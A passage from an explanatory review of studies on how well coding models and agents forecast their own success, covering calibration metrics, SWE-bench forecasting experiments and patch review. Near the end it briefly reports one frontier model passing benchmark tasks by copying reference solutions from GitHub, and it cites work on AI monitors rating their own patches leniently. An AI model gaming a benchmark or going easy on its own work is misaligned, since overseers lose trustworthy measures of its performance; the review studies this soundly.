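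Lin and colleagues also grouped similar tasks into clusters and fitted a separate Platt correction to each cluster. This helped most on the review comments and less on bugs and vulnerabilities. They report results for the clustering settings that scored best on the calibration metrics, so the gain could be smaller on new data. *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation* (2025) describes a related idea for function synthesis. Its corrections account for problem complexity, code length and programming language, and they beat standard recalibration.

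### From functions to repositories

An agent usually has to fit its changes into a much larger body of code. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next how likely their code was to be secure, and compared their confidence on isolated functions with their confidence on repositories.

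The function benchmark has 100 Python tasks, each designed to elicit code with a particular vulnerability. The repository benchmark has 125 tasks in C, Java, PHP and Python. For each repository task, the model received a description of a known vulnerability and up to 50,000 tokens of the project's code, and had to write a patch. On both benchmarks, code counted as secure only if it passed the functional tests and resisted an attack.

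The paper contains two sets of ECE values. One comes from the main comparison and the other from an analysis of patches that failed to build (that is, to compile or install in the project):

| Model | Functions, main comparison | Repositories, main comparison | Functions, build analysis | Repositories, build analysis | Only patches that built |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
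| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

Siddiq and colleagues find that calibration error rises on repositories for every model, but by different amounts. In the main comparison, it rises by a factor of 4.5 for Gemini, 3.0 for Qwen and 1.7 for GPT-4o-mini. In the build analysis, the factors are 3.5, 1.5 and 1.4. Their summary that the error roughly triples to quadruples therefore overstates the increase for GPT-4o-mini in both analyses and for Qwen in the build analysis.

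Much of the increase in ECE comes from patches that don't build, which the researchers label insecure because nobody can test an attack on them. By their calculation, these patches account for 82% of the increase for GPT-4o-mini, 58% for Gemini and 45% for Qwen. Among patches that built, GPT-4o-mini's ECE was 4 points higher than on functions, and Gemini's was 27 points higher.

The overconfidence gap grew from functions to repositories mainly because the models reported far more confidence, while their success rates changed much less. Adding each gap in the main comparison to the matching success rate gives the average confidence. GPT-4o-mini's average confidence rose from about 54% on functions to 86% on repositories, Gemini's from 24% to 83%, and Qwen's from 26% to 79%. Success rates went from 14% to 16% for GPT-4o-mini, from 17% to 11% for Gemini, and from 6% to 7% for Qwen.

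The change of task may account for some of the increase. A model that has just patched a named vulnerability has more reason to be confident that its code is secure than a model that has written a new function. The study therefore can't show how much of the increase comes from the size and complexity of repositories.

On the function benchmark, the prompt also didn't match the labels. The prompt told the model to assume that its code passed the functional tests and then asked whether the code was secure, but the researchers labelled code that failed those tests as insecure. A model could therefore give a good answer to the question and still look overconfident.

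This affects how to interpret the study's most successful remedy, which was to discard code that failed the functional tests and recalculate the scores. Doing so lowered ECE by 31% to 39% but removed 46% to 86% of the outputs. The researchers applied this filter to confidence reports they had already collected, so the models hadn't learned anything from the test results. Part of the improvement probably came from making the label match the question.

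The models' confidence that their code worked was even more poorly calibrated. On the function benchmark, the ECE for passing the functional tests ranged from 0.42 to 0.78.

### Why recalibration adds so little

Recalibration can't help distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones when a model is about equally confident in both. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) give an unusually clear example in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*. They tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on Python tasks, using stricter tests than the original benchmarks. One of them, CodeLlama, solved 174 of the 378 tasks in MBPP+, or 46%. Its average token probability was 0.925 on the programs that passed and 0.919 on those that failed.

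Platt scaling reduced the Brier score of this measure from 0.459 to 0.248, which looks like a great improvement. But the skill score afterwards was only about 0.001. The arithmetic shows why. A forecaster that always reported 92%, roughly CodeLlama's mean, would have scored:

0.46 × 0.54 + (0.92 − 0.46)² = 0.248 + 0.212 = 0.460

The first term is the score for always reporting the base rate, and the second is the penalty for being 46 points too confident. CodeLlama's original score was almost identical to this constant forecaster's. Recalibration removed the penalty, leaving a score almost identical to that from reporting 46% every time.

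A team could learn from the corrected numbers that fewer than half of these programs work, but the numbers would hardly help it decide which ones to check.

Other measures weren't much better. Rathnasuriya and Yang tried 17 measures based on the generated code, including agreement between repeated attempts. For each model and benchmark, the best measure had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.70. Asking a language model to estimate how likely the code was to pass, which is close to asking for a confidence report, gave AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.63.

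The code a model was most confident in was sometimes its least accurate. On BigCodeBench, a benchmark whose tasks use many software libraries, CodeLlama solved 6.5% of tasks overall but none of the tenth on which its average token probability was highest. On MBPP+, selecting tasks the same way raised accuracy from 46% to 66%, so testing on MBPP+ alone would not have revealed the problem.

Rathnasuriya and Yang's *Beyond Confidence* studies models that classify existing code. It explains that recalibration barely changed which risky predictions a user would accept because a correction that keeps the confidence reports in the same order can't change which predictions are in the most confident 20%. For CodeBERT on vulnerability detection, isotonic regression cut the ECE of one measure from 12.9% to 2.2%, but a score for how well the measure chose which predictions to accept stayed near 0.754.

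This applies only when the user accepts a fixed share of predictions, since a user with a fixed threshold may accept far fewer after recalibration. Isotonic regression can also make the choice of predictions slightly worse, because it gives many different reports the same corrected value and the user must then break ties arbitrarily.

### What applies to agents

The argument about order applies to any confidence report, including one that an agent writes after hours of work. A study that recalibrates agents' reports therefore needs to give skill or AUROC along with ECE.

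The mismatch between question and label could also affect agents. An agent might report 90% confidence that it has fixed the bug described in an issue, while the success label also requires that the patch break nothing else. Evaluators should ask the agent about the same outcome that the evaluation program checks.

It's less clear whether the least likely token would be useful for agents. An agent's run can contain thousands of tokens of searches, commands and commentary, and the least likely one may have nothing to do with the fix. Researchers would probably have to restrict the measure to the edited code, and would need a model that exposes its token probabilities.

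The error rates themselves don't carry over to the agents of late 2026, which are far stronger than GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeLlama. Rathnasuriya and Yang also warn that tool use and repeated feedback may change how overconfidence arises. The clearest example is build failures, which explained most of GPT-4o-mini's extra calibration error on repositories. An agent can run the build, read the error message and correct the patch before it reports anything.

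Testing could raise or lower an agent's confidence. A failed test gives it a good reason to lower its estimate, which should improve discrimination. But the agent will usually fix the failures it finds, so most of the remaining bad patches are ones that passed its own checks, and it may be just as confident in these as in the good ones.

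## Forecasts of success before and during SWE-bench Verified tasks

A model can learn about its chances of success by working on a task or by seeing how its earlier tasks turned out. In a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Barkan and colleagues tested both. They first tested a simpler case, in which the model had seen only the task description.

### Forecasts from the description alone

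The researchers tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families on the 1,140 short Python problems in BigCodeBench. Each model read a problem and replied with only a percentage. The researchers told it not to solve the problem yet and warned that predicting success and then failing would be "a very costly mistake". In a separate conversation, the model wrote the function, and tests determined whether it was correct.

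Despite the warning, every model forecast a higher success rate than it achieved. Most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't.

Barkan and colleagues ranked the models in each family by average score on several benchmarks to see whether stronger models do better. The Llama and GPT families showed no trend in overconfidence or AUROC. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell with each step up in capability and AUROC appeared to rise, though most Claude models still had lower AUROCs than several Llama and GPT models.

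The rise in AUROC is better evidence of self-knowledge than the shrinking gap, because the gap also shrinks when an overconfident model solves more tasks while giving the same forecasts. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar effect on other kinds of questions. The models it tested had 88% average confidence and 79% accuracy, and were more overconfident on harder questions. A fixed set of tasks is easier for a stronger model, which should reduce its overconfidence even if it is no better at predicting which tasks it will solve. The Llama and GPT models didn't become less overconfident in this way, presumably because their forecasts rose along with their success rates.

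For this experiment and the next, the researchers switched off hidden reasoning, the text that some models write for themselves before they answer, because a model could have used it to solve the whole problem before giving its forecast. However, people now rarely use coding models without hidden reasoning. A model that reasons first might notice an awkward library or an ambiguous instruction and lower its estimate.

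### Nine contracts

In the second experiment, the prompt cast the model as a software contractor and offered it nine BigCodeBench tasks, one after another. For each task, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined the contract. An accepted contract earned the model a dollar if it succeeded and lost it a dollar if it failed.

To build the sequences, the researchers took 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. There are 512 ways to fill nine places with solvable and unsolvable tasks. They used each arrangement once, drawing the tasks at random. (GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later, so for these two they replaced any tasks that no longer fitted.)

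Across the 512 sequences there are 4,608 contracts, and exactly half are solvable. A model that accepts them all can expect to win $2,304 and lose $2,304. Declining them all also earns nothing, and so does accepting half of them at random, because what matters is which contracts the model accepts:

Expected profit per contract = ½ × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted)

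A model that could predict its results perfectly would earn 50 cents per contract.

Earlier contracts stayed in the conversation, along with the model's submitted code, the outcomes and its running profit. The prompt told the model to treat any failure on an accepted contract as a sign of overconfidence. When the model declined a contract, it had no outcome to learn from.

By the ninth contract, a model that had accepted everything would have failed about four of its eight attempts. A forecast based only on that record would have been about 50%, but every model's average forecast was still above 50%.

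The models differed much more in how their choices changed. GPT-4.1's forecasts and acceptance rate hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5's average forecast fell only a little, but by the fifth contract it was accepting only about half of its offers, and its profit rose even though its AUROC did not improve. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end, with only slight gains in AUROC. Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model, so greater general capability didn't guarantee better results. In several smaller models, AUROC got worse with experience.

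It may seem odd that a model can earn more without getting any better at telling the contracts apart. An invented model shows how. Suppose it gives only two forecasts over 100 contracts, half of them solvable:

| Forecast | Contracts | Successes if accepted | Profit implied by the forecast | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 40 | $54 | $20 |
| 80% | 40 | 10 | $24 | −$20 |

This model's AUROC is 0.70, so its forecasts contain useful information, but both forecasts are above the break-even point of 50%. A model that maximizes profit according to its own forecasts would therefore accept all 100 contracts. Its forecasts imply a total profit of $78, but it would actually make nothing.

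Accepting the contracts at 80% is rational given the forecast, which implies an average gain of 60 cents each. They actually lose 50 cents each on average, because only a quarter of them succeed. If the model declines every contract with a forecast below 90%, it earns $20. Its forecasts and AUROC stay the same, but its decisions now use information that they didn't use before.

If the forecasts were recalibrated to 67% and 25%, the ordinary 50% threshold would select the same 60 contracts. Combining the recalibrated forecasts with a 90% threshold would be a mistake, because the model would then decline every contract.

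*Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?*, an earlier version of the paper, attributes the gains of the Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 to greater risk aversion. The final abstract instead emphasizes that some models became less overconfident. Both changes occurred, but acceptance rates fell much more than forecasts did.

It's harder to say how much of this caution came from the failures. The prompt included an instruction from the start to decline any contract the model wasn't confident about, and a reminder before each new contract to reflect on its record. GPT-4.1 received the same instructions and barely changed, so the reminders can't be enough on their own. Running the experiment with the reminders but without the outcomes would have shown what the outcomes added.

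### Do the forecasts guide the choices?

Barkan and colleagues tested whether the models' decisions to accept or decline were consistent with their stated forecasts. They looked for a threshold forecast above which a model accepts and below which it declines, and allowed this threshold to depend on how much money the model had made or lost so far. For every model, the best thresholds correctly predicted nearly all of its decisions.

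They also worked out what the thresholds imply about how much the model values money. At the threshold p, a rational agent is indifferent between accepting and declining, which means that

p × (value of the next dollar gained) = (1 − p) × (value of the last dollar gained)

An agent with a threshold of 50% values the next dollar as much as the last one and is risk-neutral, while an agent with a threshold of 80% values the next dollar only a quarter as much as the last. All the models were risk-averse by this measure, though most were less so once they had lost more than two dollars.

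Every model's implied utility (the value it places on its total profit) rises with profit. The researchers take this as further evidence of rationality, but it adds little, because by the equation above, any thresholds between 0 and 100% imply that an extra dollar has positive value. The implied preferences can also be extreme, since at a constant 80% threshold, a fifth dollar would be worth 1/256 as much as the first. The models seem more likely to have been following the instruction to be careful, or partly discounting their own forecasts, than to have cared so little about a fifth dollar.

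So the case rests mainly on how well the thresholds predicted the decisions, and that result also needs careful interpretation. If a model accepts nearly every contract, a very low threshold will predict its decisions well whatever its forecasts are. Sonnet 3.5's decisions are more informative because it declined about half of its later contracts. The researchers also fitted a separate threshold at each level of profit and gave every level equal weight in the average, even though some levels are rare. Only two of the 512 sequences allow a model to be eight dollars ahead when the ninth contract arrives.

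The close match may also arise because the model wrote its forecast and its decision in a single line, with the forecast first. After writing "40%", it may decline simply because accepting would look inconsistent.

Models don't always act in line with their stated confidence. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to forecast real events and then bet on them at market odds. Each model bet on the side its own forecast favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against their forecasts. The models also frequently didn't use a search tool that was sure to give the right answer, even when their confidence in their own answer was near zero.

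The best evidence on the other side comes from Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They asked four models factual multiple-choice questions, collected stated confidence in a separate pass, and later offered the same questions with an option to decline. Stated confidence helped predict which questions a model would decline, even after they accounted for the model's token probabilities. They also directly altered the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B. The model declined less often when they pushed this activity towards the pattern found on high-confidence questions, and more often when they pushed it the other way.

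That experiment shows that an internal confidence signal affects the choice, but it doesn't quite show that the written number does. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that stated confidence and token probability each reflect the internal signal incompletely. They also found that stated confidence was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) goes further, as its title indicates. The contract experiment is consistent with these findings, since the forecasts predicted the models' choices much better than they predicted success.

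Barkan and colleagues didn't vary the stakes, so their results don't show whether a model would raise its threshold if the penalty for failure were larger. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 100. The models mostly kept answering even at high penalties, and lost far more than they would have under a simple rule based on their stated confidence. A team that loses nine times as much from a bad patch as it gains from a good one would therefore be safer applying its own 90% threshold to well-calibrated reports than leaving the choice to the model.

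### A forecast after every tool call

In the third experiment, Barkan and colleagues ran full agents on 499 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, leaving one out because of a technical problem. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) call the benchmark one of the best public tests of coding agents but say it is limited by its focus on simple bug fixes in familiar repositories.

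The agents could make up to 70 tool calls, which was rarely too few. After each call, the researchers told the agent how many it had used and asked how likely it was to resolve the issue with the rest. After the agent submitted its patch, they asked how likely it was that the edits had worked. They tested five OpenAI models and five Claude models. They counted a model tested at two reasoning settings as two models, so GPT-5.1 appears once with reasoning off and once with medium effort.

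They expected forecasts to improve as the agent read the code and tried things out. For most of the ten, this didn't happen. The average forecast rose during the work for every Claude Sonnet model, which made these models more overconfident. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident, and it was the weakest model in the group. (Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite pattern on SWE-bench Pro, where confidence fell during the work.)

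Discrimination improved more often than calibration did, but only in OpenAI models. The forecast after submission had a clearly higher AUROC than the one after the first tool call for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off. GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning effort didn't show this improvement, and neither did any Claude model.

The Sonnet models' AUROC rose in the early steps and then fell below where it had started. These models became confident quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on tasks they went on to fail. In a hypothetical case where every forecast starts at about 70%, forecasts after ten calls might be near 90% for future successes and 75% for future failures, which separates the two groups well. By the end, both might be near 95%, with most of that separation lost.

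For a team that wants to stop hopeless runs, an early forecast from a Sonnet model would therefore have been more useful than a late one. Several Sonnet models separated successes from failures significantly better when asked to look back at their finished work after submission than when asked for a forecast just before it. The improvement may not be due entirely to reflection, because the question also changed from whether the agent would resolve the issue to whether its edits had resolved it.

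Barkan and colleagues also expected models with hidden reasoning to forecast better, since reasoning training might teach them to notice and correct mistakes. These models did no better than the others, and some did worse. This result adds evidence that the first two experiments couldn't provide, because they had to leave out hidden reasoning. But it doesn't show how reasoning would affect a forecast made before any work, because even the first forecast in this experiment came after a tool call.

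The step-by-step curves include forecasts from runs that had already ended. If an agent submitted its patch after 12 calls, the researchers carried its twelfth forecast forward to every later step. The average at step 50 therefore combines current forecasts from runs still in progress with final forecasts from runs that ended earlier. The same step can also fall at different stages of a run, since the tenth call is near the end of a 12-call run but near the beginning of a 60-call run.

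Asking for a forecast after every call may also have changed how the agent worked. The agent could see its earlier forecasts and may have kept its new ones close to them. The researchers told it that they were evaluating the accuracy of its forecasts, not its success on the task, though they also asked it to try its best. A developer's agent would normally put success on the task first. The paper doesn't compare these runs with uninterrupted ones, so it can't show whether the questions affected success rates or led the agent to check its work more often.

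There is also no human baseline for these forecasts. Barkan and colleagues cite a study by Cash and colleagues in which models were about as good as people, or better, at predicting what they would get right, but its tasks were trivia and the interpretation of drawings. Having programmers forecast and then attempt hundreds of repository tasks would cost far more. It is therefore unclear whether an engineer halfway through fixing an unfamiliar bug would forecast better than these agents did.

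The newest models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both date from late 2025, so the study's curves may not describe the agents developers use now. The researchers have published their code and prompts, so anyone with access to a newer model can repeat the three experiments on it.

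## Forecasts before, during and after SWE-bench Pro tasks

Stopping an agent after every tool call to ask for a forecast may change its behavior. Kaddour and colleagues instead asked a second agent built on the same model. Their February 2026 study tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 randomly chosen SWE-bench Pro tasks. GPT solved 35, Gemini 22 and Claude 27.

### What the forecasters saw and reported

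The forecasting agent can read the repository but can't change it. Before the work, it sees the issue and the existing code, and estimates the chance that an agent will solve the task. After the work, it also sees the finished patch and estimates the chance that the patch is correct. In a variant of this review, the prompt tells it to look for bugs. Read-only access makes reviewing harder, because a developer who doubted a patch would probably run it, but this agent has to judge by reading whether the patch will pass tests it has never seen.

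| Model and success rate | Forecast | Mean confidence | AUROC (95% interval) | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before | 70% | 0.62 (0.50 to 0.74) | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| | After | 73% | 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| | After, bug-finding | 61% | 0.55 (0.43 to 0.67) | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before | 99% | 0.53 (0.39 to 0.67) | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| | After | 77% | 0.51 (0.37 to 0.65) | 0.66 | 0.65 |
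| | After, bug-finding | 62% | 0.57 (0.43 to 0.71) | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before | 64% | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.77) | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| | After | 61% | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.68) | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| | After, bug-finding | 47% | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.77) | 0.24 | 0.26 |

The intervals here come from a standard approximation based on each AUROC and the numbers of successes and failures, assuming the tasks are independent.

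The overconfidence is far too large to be sampling error. GPT's reviewer gave an average estimate of 73%, while the 95% Wilson interval for GPT's success rate goes up only to 45%. The abstract highlights the 77% that Gemini reported after the work, but Gemini's forecasts before the work were worse, averaging 99%. All nine Brier scores are above, and therefore worse than, the 0.25 that a forecaster would get from always answering 50%.

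The scores also show roughly where the reliability curves lie. Before the work, ECE is within about a point of the overconfidence gap for every model, so nearly all of each curve is on or below the diagonal. After the work, ECE exceeds the gap by 3 points for GPT and Claude and by 11 for Gemini. Some groups must therefore lie above the diagonal, meaning their patches succeeded more often than the reviewer expected.

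Gemini's reviewer probably rejected a fair number of patches with great confidence, but the patches it rejected were about as good as those it accepted. If it had given 100% to 77 patches and 0% to the other 23, and 22% of each group had passed, its ECE and Brier score would both be 0.65 and its AUROC would be 0.5. These closely match the published figures of 0.66, 0.65 and 0.51.

### Why the patch didn't clearly help

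AUROC was slightly higher for forecasts made before the work than after it for all three models, even though seeing the finished patch ought to make it easier to predict whether it passes. The differences are 0.04 for GPT, 0.02 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude, which are small relative to the intervals. According to the paper's abstract, the differences are not always significant, but the abstract in the ICLR listing omits this caveat. It is safer to conclude that seeing the patch didn't clearly help than that it made the forecasts worse.

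The evidence that doing the work harmed calibration is weaker still. Kaddour and colleagues write that their agents were less well calibrated after the work than before it, but ECE rose only for GPT. It fell from 0.77 to 0.66 for Gemini and barely changed for Claude.

The lack of improvement still needs explaining, because a reviewer of a finished patch doesn't have to allow for luck in the run, as a forecaster does. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of solving each of half the tasks and a 10% chance of solving each of the rest. A forecaster who knew these chances exactly would have an AUROC of only about 0.77. A perfect judge of the finished patches would have an AUROC of 1, far above what the reviewers achieved.

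One explanation in the paper is that the reviewer anchors on familiar reasoning. It runs on the same model as the agent that wrote the patch, so it may well be misled by the same arguments. Kaddour and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that language models struggle to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. The reviewer's read-only access would make the problem worse, since it can't run tests whose failures could correct its assessment. It may also be easier to recognize a hard task than an error in a plausible patch.

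### Do models favour their own patches?

If reviewers simply preferred their own model's work, a team could fix the problem by using a different model. Kaddour and colleagues checked this by having GPT and Gemini review each other's patches as well as their own, with a sample of 25. These were the average confidence reports:

| Reviewer | GPT's patches | Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 74% | 51% |
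| Gemini | 91% | 72% |

Both GPT and Gemini rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, and Gemini did so by 19 points. GPT's row alone would suggest strong self-preference, but GPT solved more of the 100 tasks, so both reviewers may have rated its patches higher because they were better. Gemini also gave both sets of patches higher ratings than GPT did.

Averaging along the diagonals of the table cancels out these two effects. The reviewers gave their own model's patches 73% on average and the other model's patches 71%. This difference of about 2 points is the estimated self-preference, compared with overconfidence gaps of 39 and 55 points in the main experiment. With 25 patches, the true effect could easily be several times larger, but it would still be much too small to explain the gaps.

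Having the other model review a patch didn't improve discrimination either. GPT's AUROC was 0.55 on its own patches and 0.39 on Gemini's. Gemini's AUROC was 0.57 on its own patches and 0.55 on GPT's. The sample had so few successes that the 0.39 could well be due to chance.

The test is narrow because its reviewer is a fresh agent, which reads the patch as someone else's work. An agent might be more lenient when rating a patch it has just written in the same conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias: When AI Monitors Go Easy on Themselves* (2026) studies how models rate their own SWE-bench patches. It uses only issues that a weaker model failed to solve, which should yield more of the plausible but wrong patches that a lenient rater could approve.

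### Falling confidence during the work

Kaddour and colleagues also collected forecasts at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through each run. Confidence fell as the work went on, a pattern they call "cold feet". It fell by about the same amount in successful and failed runs, and the average confidence of the two groups stayed close. The change in confidence between the 25% and 75% checkpoints was almost no help in predicting the outcome.

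By contrast, a well-calibrated forecaster's average report must equal the base rate at every checkpoint, so the average over all runs should stay level. As evidence comes in, its forecasts should rise in the runs that will succeed and fall in the others, with the total rise equal to the total fall. With Claude's 27 successes and 73 failures, an average rise of 20 points in the successful runs would be offset by an average fall of about 7 points in the failed ones.

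When confidence falls equally in successful and failed runs, an overconfident forecaster's ECE improves because its average confidence moves closer to the base rate, but it gets no better at telling which runs will succeed. A team that stopped every run whose confidence had dropped by 10 points would therefore stop about the same share of runs that would have succeeded as of runs that would have failed. A team also can't tell that a live run is 25% complete until the run ends, so it would have to ask for forecasts after a fixed number of steps or at a fixed share of the budget.

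In *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey argue that the usual scores can hide problems like this. At each point in a run, a team needs to know the chance of success given everything that has happened so far. None of the standard measures they examine is designed to give the best expected score only to a forecaster who reports that chance. They show that a version of ECE for whole runs is "resolution-blind", meaning it can't distinguish informative forecasts from uninformative ones.

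### Bug-finding prompts

The instruction to look for bugs gave the best calibration of any method in the study. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The reviewer may have found real bugs and lowered its confidence in the patches that have them, which would add information, or the prompt may just have lowered its confidence in all patches.

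GPT's average report fell by about 12 points, and its ECE also fell by 12 points. Subtracting 12 points from each original report, without opening any files, would have lowered the ECE by about the same amount.

The Brier score can separate the two effects, because it equals the square of the overconfidence gap plus the variance of the individual errors. Subtracting the same number from every report changes only the gap. Applied to the published scores, this gives:

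| Model | Fall in Brier score | From the smaller gap | From everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Rounding in the published figures could change the last column by about 0.01. Even allowing for that, most of the improvement for every model came from lower forecasts overall.

Kaddour and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing, for each model, how far the prompt lowered confidence in patches that passed and in patches that failed. A uniform shift would lower both equally, while a reviewer that finds real bugs should lose more confidence in the failing patches. For GPT, confidence fell by nearly the same amount in both groups, and the average difference between them grew only from 1 point to 3.

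The other two models' estimates fell more on failures than on successes, which raised the difference between the two from −2 points to 10 for Gemini and from 5 to 12 for Claude. The paper concludes that the prompt improved discrimination for both, but the p-values were 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude (and 0.69 for GPT), so differences this large could fairly easily arise by chance. Claude's result is the most promising because its AUROC also rose from 0.55 to 0.64, though that only returned it to the AUROC of Claude's forecasts before any patch existed.

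Confidence scores with an AUROC of 0.64 give a team little help in deciding which patches to read. If the scores of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, a team that read the 50 lowest-scoring of Claude's 100 patches would find about 40 of the 73 failures, compared with 36 or 37 if it picked 50 at random.

A prompt that encourages suspicion can also lead the reviewer to reject good code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution, and asked whether the code met the requirement. The models wrongly rejected correct code more often when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a corrected version. That prompt differs from an instruction to look for bugs, but both encourage the model to find fault. In the SWE-bench Pro study, wrongly rejecting correct patches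 would hardly affect the calibration scores, because only 22 to 35 patches per model were recorded as correct.

Because success rates are low, almost any reason for pessimism improves the scores. A reviewer that answered 0% for every patch would have an ECE and a Brier score both equal to the success rate. On Gemini's patches, both would be 0.22, far better than Gemini's 0.53 and 0.51 when looking for bugs. On Claude's patches, both would be 0.27, close to Claude's 0.24 and 0.26.

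### Platt scaling on 100 tasks

For GPT, Platt scaling did much better than the bug-finding prompt, reducing ECE to 0.01. But the scaling had to be fitted and scored on the same 100 tasks, so this figure is weak evidence that it would do as well on new ones.

If the researchers fitted the function to the same 100 tasks they scored it on, a result near 0 was almost guaranteed. GPT's reports contain so little information that Platt scaling would move nearly all of them close to the success rate.

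A proper test on separate tasks would usually give a higher ECE even if the method worked perfectly. With 50 tasks for fitting and 50 for testing, the success rates in the two halves would typically differ by about 8 points by chance, so an ECE of 0.01 would be unlikely. Cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn, could give a pooled ECE near 0 because errors in the different parts largely cancel.

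So the 0.01 reflects Platt scaling having moved GPT's average report to 35%. It isn't evidence that the correction would work on the next 100 tasks, let alone on another repository, and AUROC is still 0.58 after scaling. The bug-finding prompt does have one advantage over Platt scaling. It doesn't need a record of past outcomes, so a team can use it on the first day.

### Combining forecasts

Kaddour and colleagues also combined each forecast from before the work with the ordinary review after it. They tried taking the average, the minimum and the maximum of the two.

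Taking the lower one gave an ECE of 0.32 for GPT, 0.65 for Gemini and 0.31 for Claude. GPT's result is almost as good as with the bug-finding prompt, even though the reviewer wasn't asked to look for bugs. This also suggests that GPT's reports were poorly calibrated mostly because their numbers were too high. Gemini's ECE was barely better than the 0.66 from its ordinary review.

Taking the higher of the two forecasts gave the study's highest AUROC, 0.68 for GPT, but also GPT's worst ECE, 0.44. The higher forecast is low only when both are low, so a low value reflects doubt in two separate assessments of the task. Most of the other values are far too high, which worsens calibration but doesn't affect AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. The same rule gave an AUROC of 0.65 for Claude but only 0.51 for Gemini. Because 0.68 is the best of 18 AUROCs in the study, it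 probably overstates how well the method works.

The paper suggests using forecasts made before the work starts to choose which tasks to give an agent, and the bug-finding review to decide whether to accept a patch. But even with the bug-finding prompt, average confidence was 20 to 40 points too high. A team that accepted every patch with reported confidence above 90% would still need data on its own outcomes to know how many of those patches were correct. Kaddour and colleagues warn against using the prompt to justify removing human oversight.

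### How far the verdicts can be trusted

Some of the patches recorded as failures were probably correct. Five months after the study, an OpenAI audit found that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from OpenLibrary, a project in the benchmark, where the instructions specified a single space but the hidden test required two.

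Other verdicts wrongly pass incorrect solutions. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong about 100 randomly chosen tasks, found that lenient tests were the most common fault. One task from the forum software NodeBB required letting users register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. OpenAI's human reviewers chose weak tests as the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark, so the two audits differ on which kind of error is more common.

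Most of the faults found in a later repair of the benchmark make correct patches fail. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks. They classified about 400 of these as having unstated requirements, contradictory instructions, or defects in the grading program or its environment, and another 56 as having leaked solutions or insufficient tests. Earlier verdicts on a repaired task may still be correct, since many of the changes were to grading files or only made an instruction more exact. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a separate repair, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which revised 102 tasks, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow.

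As a rough estimate of the effect, suppose that 20 of GPT's 100 verdicts were wrong, with 15 correct patches marked as failures and 5 bad patches marked as successes. A reviewer that reported 100% for every correct patch and 0% for every bad one would then average 45%, against a recorded success rate of 35%, and its AUROC would be 0.81. Wrong verdicts on this scale would therefore explain about 10 points of overconfidence. GPT's gap was 39 points and its AUROC was 0.58, so most of the problem would remain.

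Agents may also have passed some tasks without solving them. Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. Once they blocked access, it passed only 237 of those. If any agents in the February study did this, their successes would depend on whether they found the fix online, which a forecaster couldn't judge from the task.

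### One hundred tasks, one outcome each

Kaddour and colleagues list the sample size as a limitation and note that Gemini had only 22 successes. The overconfidence is still clear, but the comparisons between methods are less certain because most of the differences in AUROC are smaller than 0.1.

The AUROC intervals above are probably also too narrow, because outcomes for tasks from the same repository may be correlated. The public version of SWE-bench Pro draws its tasks from 11 repositories, so a random sample of 100 tasks would include about nine from each. If outcomes within a repository had a correlation of 0.1, the interval for the success rate would be about a third wider, and the AUROC intervals would probably widen too.

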